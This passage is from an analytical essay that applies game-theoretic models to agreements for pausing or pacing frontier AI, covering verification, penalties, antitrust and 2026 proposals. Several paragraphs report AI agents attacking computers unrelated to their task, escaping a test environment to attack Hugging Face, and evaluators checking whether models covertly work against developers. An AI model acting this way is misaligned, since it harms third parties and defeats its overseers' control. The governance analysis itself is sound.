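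$$g \le \frac{(q-f)\,\delta\,l}{1-\delta(1-f)}.$$

At an arrival hazard of 5 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent raises the required detection probability from 32 to 40 per cent, and one of 5 per cent raises it to 52 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is above about 17 per cent, restraint fails even when every defection is detected.

Green and Porter's firms limit the damage from false alarms by punishing only for a while. With $q = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, seven periods of racing after each alarm are enough to deter defection. The agreement is then worth about 8.3 to each party, compared with 7.0 if the first alarm ends it and 10.3 if false alarms never happen. A cartel can start again after a price war, but AI rivals may not be able to. Even at a hazard of 5 per cent per period, AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving within those seven periods, and renewed racing would presumably bring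 it closer.

False alarms also limit what the parties gain from adding more checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six independent checks each have a 10 per cent chance of catching a defection and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. Together they catch 47 per cent of defections, which would be more than enough if there were no false alarms. But they also raise a false alarm in about 6 per cent of periods, so the parties need to catch 56 per cent of defections.

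### What a rival can see

How high $q$ can be depends on what the parties have agreed not to do. A large training run needs huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Carlsmith points out that the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives those who want to restrain AI development some leverage. Inspectors could also check electrical infrastructure and institutional records. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers both, along with the hardware. Small, scattered devices are harder to inspect, and the Initiative expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

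Finding out that a cluster exists is easier than finding out what it is doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a more advanced model or answering questions about recipes. The article contrasts this with the Cold War, when satellites could count the missiles that the SALT agreements limited. It also notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which, unlike atmospheric tests, nobody could detect from a distance. An AI agreement that likewise covered only what can be detected would limit large clusters but not the speed of progress.

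Algorithmic research, the search for methods that get better results from the same chips, is much harder to observe. A small team can develop and test an idea on too few chips to attract attention, and even slow progress can matter. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. If so, a secret programme with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could still advance at a tenth of the leader's pace from the same starting point. Nobody knows the true relationship, but the more sharply returns diminish, the less a limit on large clusters achieves.

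Whether a ban can hold depends on how easily rivals can detect violations. Suppose the arrival hazard is 5 per cent, and a rival has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a large secret training run but only a 5 per cent chance of detecting secret algorithmic research. With $l = 1$, a ban on large runs holds as long as the gain from defecting is no more than about 5.6 per period, while the limit for a ban on algorithmic research is about 0.46.

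People disagree about how far inspections could close this gap. AI companies already keep logs of their experiments. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to these logs and to internal messages could follow the research itself, perhaps using AI agents to search the records. By contrast, a Hoover Institution paper holds that verification makes AI fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

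Access to logs could greatly raise $q$ in laboratories that the inspectors know about. But it would not reveal secret laboratories, and it would require companies to show outsiders the ideas that give them their lead. Spying may detect some of what inspectors miss. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the United States has followed China's AI progress closely for years, probably since 2015. But a government that learns of a defection through spying may be unable to prove it without exposing the source.

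### Choosing to be visible

In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon treat visibility as something states choose. In the first stage of their model, each state decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, the states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each period, a state can comply, race openly or defect covertly, and neither state can directly observe whether the other complies.

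The first stage matters because a government can't show a rival what it doesn't know itself. If it has no record of who owns large clusters and what they use them for, it can't prove that it is complying, even when it is. In the condition above, a state that oversees its own industry raises the $q$ for its own defections. It may still benefit from doing so, because otherwise the rival has no reason to believe its promises.

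Oversight costs money and may expose secrets. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why states might not accept it. Suppose restraint is worth 1 more per period than racing, or about 10.3 in total at a hazard of 5 per cent, but is possible only if both states are transparent. Being transparent lowers a state's own payoff by 4. If both choose transparency, each gains 6.3. A state that chooses it alone loses 4, and if neither does, both get 0. This is a stag hunt, in which transparency is worthwhile for a state only if it thinks the other is at least 39 per cent likely to choose it too. If transparency lowers the payoff by 8 instead, the threshold rises to 78 per cent.

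Sytsma and Moon describe the same trap, in which doubt about a rival's willingness to be transparent keeps both states opaque, although both would prefer restraint. They also find that the state with more to lose from transparency determines whether restraint is feasible. In the example, if one state would lose more than 10.3 by being transparent, the other's willingness makes no difference unless the other is also prepared to cover part of that loss. Delay makes the choice harder. At a hazard of 20 per cent, restraint is worth only 4.2 in total, and a state has to be 96 per cent sure of its rival before it accepts a loss of 4 to be transparent.

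Sytsma and Moon also find that shared catastrophe risk gives a state some reason to comply even when nobody is watching, if it expects to suffer from a disaster it causes. If defecting adds a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would reduce the defector's payoff by 100, the expected gain from defecting falls from 3 to 1. At a hazard of 5 per cent, the required detection probability then falls from 32 to 11 per cent, and restraint remains possible up to a hazard of about 47 per cent. But fear deters only the defections that a state considers dangerous. If a state aims purely to reach AGI first and sees no added danger in what it is doing, restraint still depends on detection.

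They also conclude that verification becomes less effective as AGI appears imminent, which agrees with the simple condition. Each state acts on how close it believes AGI to be. If one puts the hazard at 5 per cent and the other at 25 per cent, the second will defect even if detection is certain, and the first has little reason to hold back if it knows this. A rumour of a breakthrough could therefore end an agreement that had worked for years. Any model of this kind has to assume what the states believe, and there is no record of past arrivals from which to estimate the hazard. The hazard also depends on the agreement itself, since AGI should arrive later if both states hold back, so confidence in a pause helps it to last.

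A model with two states as its players also leaves out what happens inside each state. A company may break the limits without its government's knowledge, and may not even know what its own systems are doing. The New Indian Express reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task without being asked to. A rival state that detected something similar could not easily tell whether it was an accident or government policy.

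Domestic oversight would help a government prevent such incidents, which adds to Sytsma and Moon's case for it. But it would also reveal accidents that the rival would otherwise not have learned about. Under a strict trigger strategy, a more transparent state's agreement could therefore collapse sooner. Transparency has to be paired with a rule that lets a state report an accident without setting off a race.

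### A shrinking time to respond

In the models so far, time runs out because AGI may arrive. In Gan's model, a pause can also become less stable because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A leader and a follower six months behind it both stop trying to make their AI more capable. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. This is longer than the original lag because most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

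During the pause, the computing power available to each side doubles every six months. After one year, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7 months, although the visible gap between them hasn't changed. The leader has to detect a secret advance and restart its own programme within that time.

In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 from joint restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1 from a race. If the leader detects the advance in time, it restarts and both get 1. With a detection probability of $q$, a secret advance has an expected value of $3.2 - 2.2q$, so the follower complies if $q$ is at least about 32 per cent. (The match with the 32 per cent in the first table is a coincidence.) As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to reach the same 32 per cent. At the start of the pause, they can take an average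 of 31 months to discover an ongoing breach, but after two years they can take only 15.

Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint. In the example, the cost exceeds this limit after 18.9 months. The table shows how different assumptions change that date.

| Assumption | Last month in which restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
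| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model assumes that all findings are true, which removes Green and Porter's problem. It also counts the follower as having won once it passes the point where the leader stopped. But Gan calculates that a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still be the first to build an AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. If only that milestone matters, the follower has much less to gain from a secret advance than the example assumes.

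Fear of catastrophe can prevent deterrence here, unlike in Sytsma and Moon's result. The leader punishes a breach by starting to race, so it will punish only if it prefers racing to letting the follower go ahead. In the main example it does, because racing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.6. Gan also considers a scenario in which a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring will deter a breach.

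The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and restraint is then possible only until month 10.4. Fear therefore makes states less tempted to defect but also less willing to punish. A state that is more afraid than its rival may struggle to make its threats believable. It could threaten to sabotage the defector's AI programme instead of racing, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither side could credibly do so without resorting to nuclear weapons.

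### Penalties that outlast the race

Since punishments within the game lose their force near the end, Sytsma and Moon recommend instruments that tie what a state gets after AGI arrives to what it did before. To include them in the condition, suppose a defector also loses $L$ when AGI arrives. Let $r$ be the probability that the others know of the defection by then and can make it pay. AGI arrives in the next period with probability $h$, in the one after that with probability $(1-h)h$, and so on, so the penalty has a weight of $\beta h/(1-\delta)$ today. Restraint holds if

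$$g \le \frac{q\,\delta\,l + r\,\beta\,h\,L}{1-\delta}.$$

The table shows how large the expected penalty $rL$ has to be if $q$ is 0.5 and the other values are as before.

| Arrival hazard | Expected loss from renewed racing | Expected penalty needed after arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | None |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.1 |

The expected penalty never has to exceed about 3.2, however close AGI is, because a later penalty carries more weight as AGI approaches. The later penalty also prevents the unravelling that a known date would cause, since a party that defects in the last period still has something to lose. A reward can have the same effect. If only states that complied receive a share of the benefits from AGI, the share a defector loses is its $L$.

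A state that gains a decisive military or economic advantage by defecting can ignore the penalty and may not need the reward for restraint. Penalties and rewards are therefore most reliable if AGI brings only a moderate advantage, in which case the temptation to defect is also smaller.

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests that the future AI system could enforce the penalty itself. Manheim proposes a public agreement that anyone who gains by defecting should lose more than they gained. A superintelligence that roughly shared human values would then know what people wanted it to do about the defection that led to its creation.

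A declaration like this would be easy to make, and might make a defector less confident of keeping its gains. But the defector would train the system, and would try to make it loyal to the defector. If the parties think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the system would enforce the agreement, and AGI is one period away, deterring a defection that gains 3 would require a penalty of about 32.

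## What the models imply for agreements on AI

In the models, restraint is easiest to sustain when no single turn offers a large gain and players can detect a defection before the defector benefits from it. It also helps if penalties are proportionate to the offence, if each party expects the others to join, and if holding back brings benefits that continue after the technology arrives. The attempts to slow AI development in 2026 had only some of these features.

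### Assurance that others will join

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the most advanced AI. They wanted the option to slow down later but did not call for a slowdown now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

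Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, but a fear of slowing down alone fits a stag hunt just as well. If it is a stag hunt, public statements can help by making each company more confident that the others will cooperate, as messages did for the players in Boczoń and colleagues' experiment. Those players made their own decisions, but most of the people who signed the statement don't decide when their company starts a training run.

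On 12 September, Amodei went further in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The law firm Holland & Knight summarises his proposal as three steps:

- Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. For example, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate, it would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer could take it further.
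- Governments, including undemocratic ones, agree on limits and on inspections to verify them.

The checkpoints in the second step would divide a large advance into smaller ones. In the last section's example, with a 5 per cent arrival hazard, rivals needed a 32 per cent chance of detecting a defection that gained 3. If checkpoints split that advance into three stages that each gained 1, and rivals could respond after any stage, an 11 per cent chance of detection at each stage would be enough. The checkpoints should probably be few and clear, because the option of partial cooperation greatly reduced cooperation in Martinez-Martinez and Normann's experiment.

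Companies could also make binding promises that are conditional, like a treaty that takes effect only if every party signs. A company could then sign safely even if it distrusted the others. As with such a treaty, though, the others may prefer to go ahead with the agreement without a company that refuses.

### When competitors agree to slow down

A binding promise between companies may also be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

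An agreement that only commits rivals to developing AI more slowly looks like a limit on output, and Holland & Knight doubts that a safety justification would protect it if a court took that view. The companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and set their timetables independently, but then none would have any assurance about the others' pace. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic was suggesting.

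Amodei recognises the problem and mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers as possible solutions. In one version of an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities, so companies would not need an agreement with each other. In another version, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. That would give strong assurance, but a developer far behind the leader might not mind failing, because it would lose little from a general pause.

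Companies can also follow a trigger strategy without any agreement, as long as each can see what the others do. American courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. The games can represent antitrust law as a rule that stops some players from exchanging messages or signing contracts.

The models are much less useful for judging the charge that a slowdown would really be a cartel. Gil Luria, a technology analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation and shape it to prevent competition. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* objects to letting companies that profit from AI decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

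Mathematically, a cartel and a safety agreement can be the same game. Green and Porter's analysis of false alarms, which the last section applied to AI rivals, was about firms conspiring to keep prices high. The two kinds of agreement differ in their effect on people outside the group, who have no payoffs in most of these models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause is worth 2 to each of four companies and that the delay in products is a loss of 10 to their customers. If the pause also spares the public an expected harm of 20, it is worth having. If it spares them only 1, the agreement is a cartel. The companies have the same reasons to keep the agreement in both cases.

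### A first move and a smaller reply

The first of Amodei's steps required no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company that day. This resembles a circle game, in which the second mover can see what the first has done. A company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy, which makes its commitment more convincing than a signature. It was also a low-risk way to begin, because letting evaluators in doesn't slow the company down if nobody follows.

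In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories welcomed calls by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft for outside evaluators. Calling for evaluators does not commit a company to accepting them, however, and the commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI carried out differ considerably.

In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

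On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work is more limited in time and scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

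Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access falls short of Altman's pledge.

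Both arrangements are mainly about safety. OpenAI's evaluators will study, for example, whether models covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. This is valuable, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know how large OpenAI's training runs are and what its unreleased models can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when rivals see new capabilities only after a delay. Evaluators could shorten that delay by promptly publishing what internal models can do. Companies may resist this. Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI worried about evaluators' findings leaking trade secrets.

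Rivals would also have to trust the evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out evaluators that an AI company owns, that do other significant business with it, or whose payment depends on their findings. But the companies still choose their own evaluators. If a company could pick a lenient one, the chance of detecting a defection would be lower than its rivals believed.

### Pauses that did not depend on rivals

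Both companies did stop some of their work in 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, and suspended work on Astra, its next model. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI had resumed training by mid-September. OpenAI paused again later that month and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

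These pauses were unilateral, and the conditions the companies announced for resuming concerned their own safeguards, not their rivals' behaviour. They are therefore weak evidence that either company would hold back when it could gain by going ahead. After the attack on Hugging Face, continuing as before might have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and further accidents, so stopping may have been best for the company whatever its competitors did.

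Pausing unilaterally isn't always a mistake in a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader may stop and wait until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader accepts losing its lead because it too would suffer from a disaster. But if it has already moved ahead of safety research, it continues to create risk while it waits, and that risk falls only as the research advances.

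A conditional pause can end when a single party changes its mind. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, each expecting the others to do the same. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed within weeks.

### Banning what others can see

The treaty that came next covered only what the parties could observe. The three governments had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to verify it. Instruments at the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer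 space and under water. It provided for no inspections, and it allows a party to withdraw with three months' notice.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, but held all the later ones underground. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The signatories kept the agreement partly because they could continue developing weapons through underground tests, so they lost little by complying.

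An AI agreement that covered only large training runs, and left out algorithmic research as the Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, might achieve less than the treaty did. The treaty banned the tests that caused most of the fallout, but a dangerous AI system is just as dangerous if its developers built it with better algorithms and fewer chips. The agreement would therefore mostly delay such systems, and the length of the delay would depend on how quickly research could replace computing power.

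*AI Breakout Time* proposes defining the limit in terms of time. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran restricted its uranium enrichment so that it would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Similarly, AI developers would stay far enough from dangerous capabilities that others could catch a violator well before it reached them.

Suppose a secret programme needs 12 months to reach a dangerous capability, and its rivals need three months to respond. Inspectors then have nine months to discover it. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month, their chance of finding it in time is about 61 per cent. If better methods let the programme reach the capability in six months, inspectors have only three months, and their chance falls to about 27 per cent. A limit on AI would therefore have to become stricter as technology improved. It would also be harder to set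 than the limit on Iran's uranium, because physicists know how much uranium a bomb requires, but nobody knows exactly when AI becomes dangerous.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, may be the most detailed plan of this kind. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would each declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, all training would take place in audited clusters, and research would be transparent. The pause is supposed to last five years, but in Gan's illustrative example, restraint could hold for only 18.9 months because computing power kept growing. Plan A would have to overcome this problem.

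### Removing the option to defect

One way to stop that growth is to stop making the chips. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarise it for a general audience in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English. They propose that factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, which run finished models but can't practically train new ones. Some would have an approved model built permanently into the hardware. As production increased, the new chips would replace the older ones.

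The proposal takes advantage of the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, that only three firms produce the high-speed memory AI chips need, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

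This measure would make defection slow and visible, whereas most of those discussed so far try to make it unattractive. In the circle of five players who each had a 10 per cent doubt about the others, holding back was worth 5.6 and defecting was worth 6, so restraint failed. If a defector first had to spend one turn restarting chip production in full view, and the others stopped cooperating as soon as it began, defecting would be worth only $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, and the players would hold back.

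Continued use of existing models also makes restraint easier to sustain. If it raised each player's benefit per turn from 1 to 1.1, holding back would be worth about 6.2, which is enough even without the delay.

Older chips are the weak point in an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. But a violator would need a great many. William Fithian, a co-author of the proposal, estimates in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus) that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. A violator might spread that many chips over 20 sites for five months. If inspectors had a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering any given site, and the discoveries were independent, the chance of escaping detection altogether would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent.

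That advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model halved every year, it would fall from 100,000 to about 3,100 after five years and about 100 after ten. A violator could fit 100 chips into one site and would have a 77 per cent chance of staying hidden for five months. If the number halved only every two years, it would still be about 3,100 after ten years.

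Eichengreen and colleagues therefore say that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly such gains come. Wesley Holliday, the third author, says "maybe 10 years" in Nautilus, assuming that both the United States and China take part. Inference-only chips might shorten the pause, since researchers could run existing models on them to look for more efficient training methods.

A fixed end date would cause a further problem. If everyone knew that the pause would end after ten years, each state would want factories ready to make training chips as soon as it ended, and might start preparing in the ninth year. This is a mild version of the unravelling in games with a known last turn. An agreement that ended only when developers met specific safety conditions would have no known end date, but it would give states a reason to argue over whether they had met those conditions.

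Mint acknowledges that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for long-term cooperation, and that a pause might fail without a complete enough count of existing chips. It also warns that developers of today's frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it. In a model of restraint, a secure profit for these developers seems like an advantage because it gives them more to lose by defecting. The models leave out what the companies could do with their power and how that could harm everyone who depended on them.

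### Penalties and lasting benefits

Proportionate penalties have received much less attention than inspections. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that the signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls and describes its November programme as part of that commitment. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation.

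An agreement to limit training could use the repayment rule from Heitzig and colleagues. Suppose four developers may each use 100 units of computing power a year, and one uses 140. With the earlier repayment factor of 1.2, its limit for the next year would fall to 64, and the limits of the other three would rise to 112 each. The total would remain 400, and a small overrun would not end the agreement. The rule only works if the extra 40 units can't give the developer a decisive advantage, since a developer that has already gained one has no reason to accept a lower limit.

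Courts can impose penalties without any agreement. In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such lawsuits make carelessness more expensive for every company the courts can reach. They may also give companies a reason to hide incidents, which would undermine the openness that Amodei's first step is meant to encourage.

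Benefits that arrive after artificial general intelligence can sustain restraint when the race is almost over, but the 2026 proposals concentrate on the period before it. The hardwired pause comes closest to offering such benefits. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that countries could set up "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. If only members had access to the results, a country that defected would lose its share.

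Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the history of nuclear weapons to argue against an AI treaty. Five states had recognised nuclear arsenals when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and four more have acquired them since. The article attributes most of the restraint among America's allies to American promises to defend them, not to the treaty. This is a fair objection to relying on a treaty's text, but it also supports the case for lasting benefits. Allies received this protection year after year, and Free Beacon points out that South Korea and Japan are reconsidering nuclear weapons as their confidence in it weakens. Three of the four new nuclear states, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty, so its record is better evidence of how hard it is to get every state to join than of how members behave.

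### States and leaders who refuse

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for this reason. Game theory can model this concern as a race in which a country that slows down alone gives its rival a better chance of winning. How much the country loses depends on its lead. With a lead of six months, a country that halved its pace while its rival continued at full speed would be level after a year. It would have longer if the rival relied on copying its ideas or had too few chips to keep up. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. A leader can therefore keep its lead through a short slowdown without an agreement, but not through a long one.

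China also has to want an agreement. According to ynet's *עמק הסיליקון רוצה לבלום את ה-AI. טראמפ וסין מסרבים לעצור*, Chinese state media condemned the September call as an American attempt to create a monopoly and block China's progress. Many of the American executives' proposals included tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such limits may slow a rival that refuses to cooperate, but if they would stay in place during a joint pause, they also give that rival less reason to cooperate. In the two-country example, joint restraint was better than a race only if the shared order was worth more than about 0.32. A country that expected permanent second place might value that order at less, and would then refuse no matter how good the inspections were.

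Talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with communication rather than limits on AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such a channel could help a government explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for a deliberate defection. Like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, it reduces the risk of misunderstanding but not the gains from racing.

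Some of the people whose cooperation matters don't think AI poses much danger. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded, and Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. In the models, a party with such beliefs may be in a deadlock, where assurance and detection don't help. The others could still offer it payments or threaten trade restrictions. They could also withhold parts of the chip supply chain, although Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching an agreement with one.

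Beliefs about the danger can also change, though most of these models treat them as fixed. Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Holliday expects that severe disruption from AI could quickly change which policies governments consider reasonable. If that happened, an agreement prepared in advance would be useful even if no government had been willing to sign it before. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for this kind of preparation.
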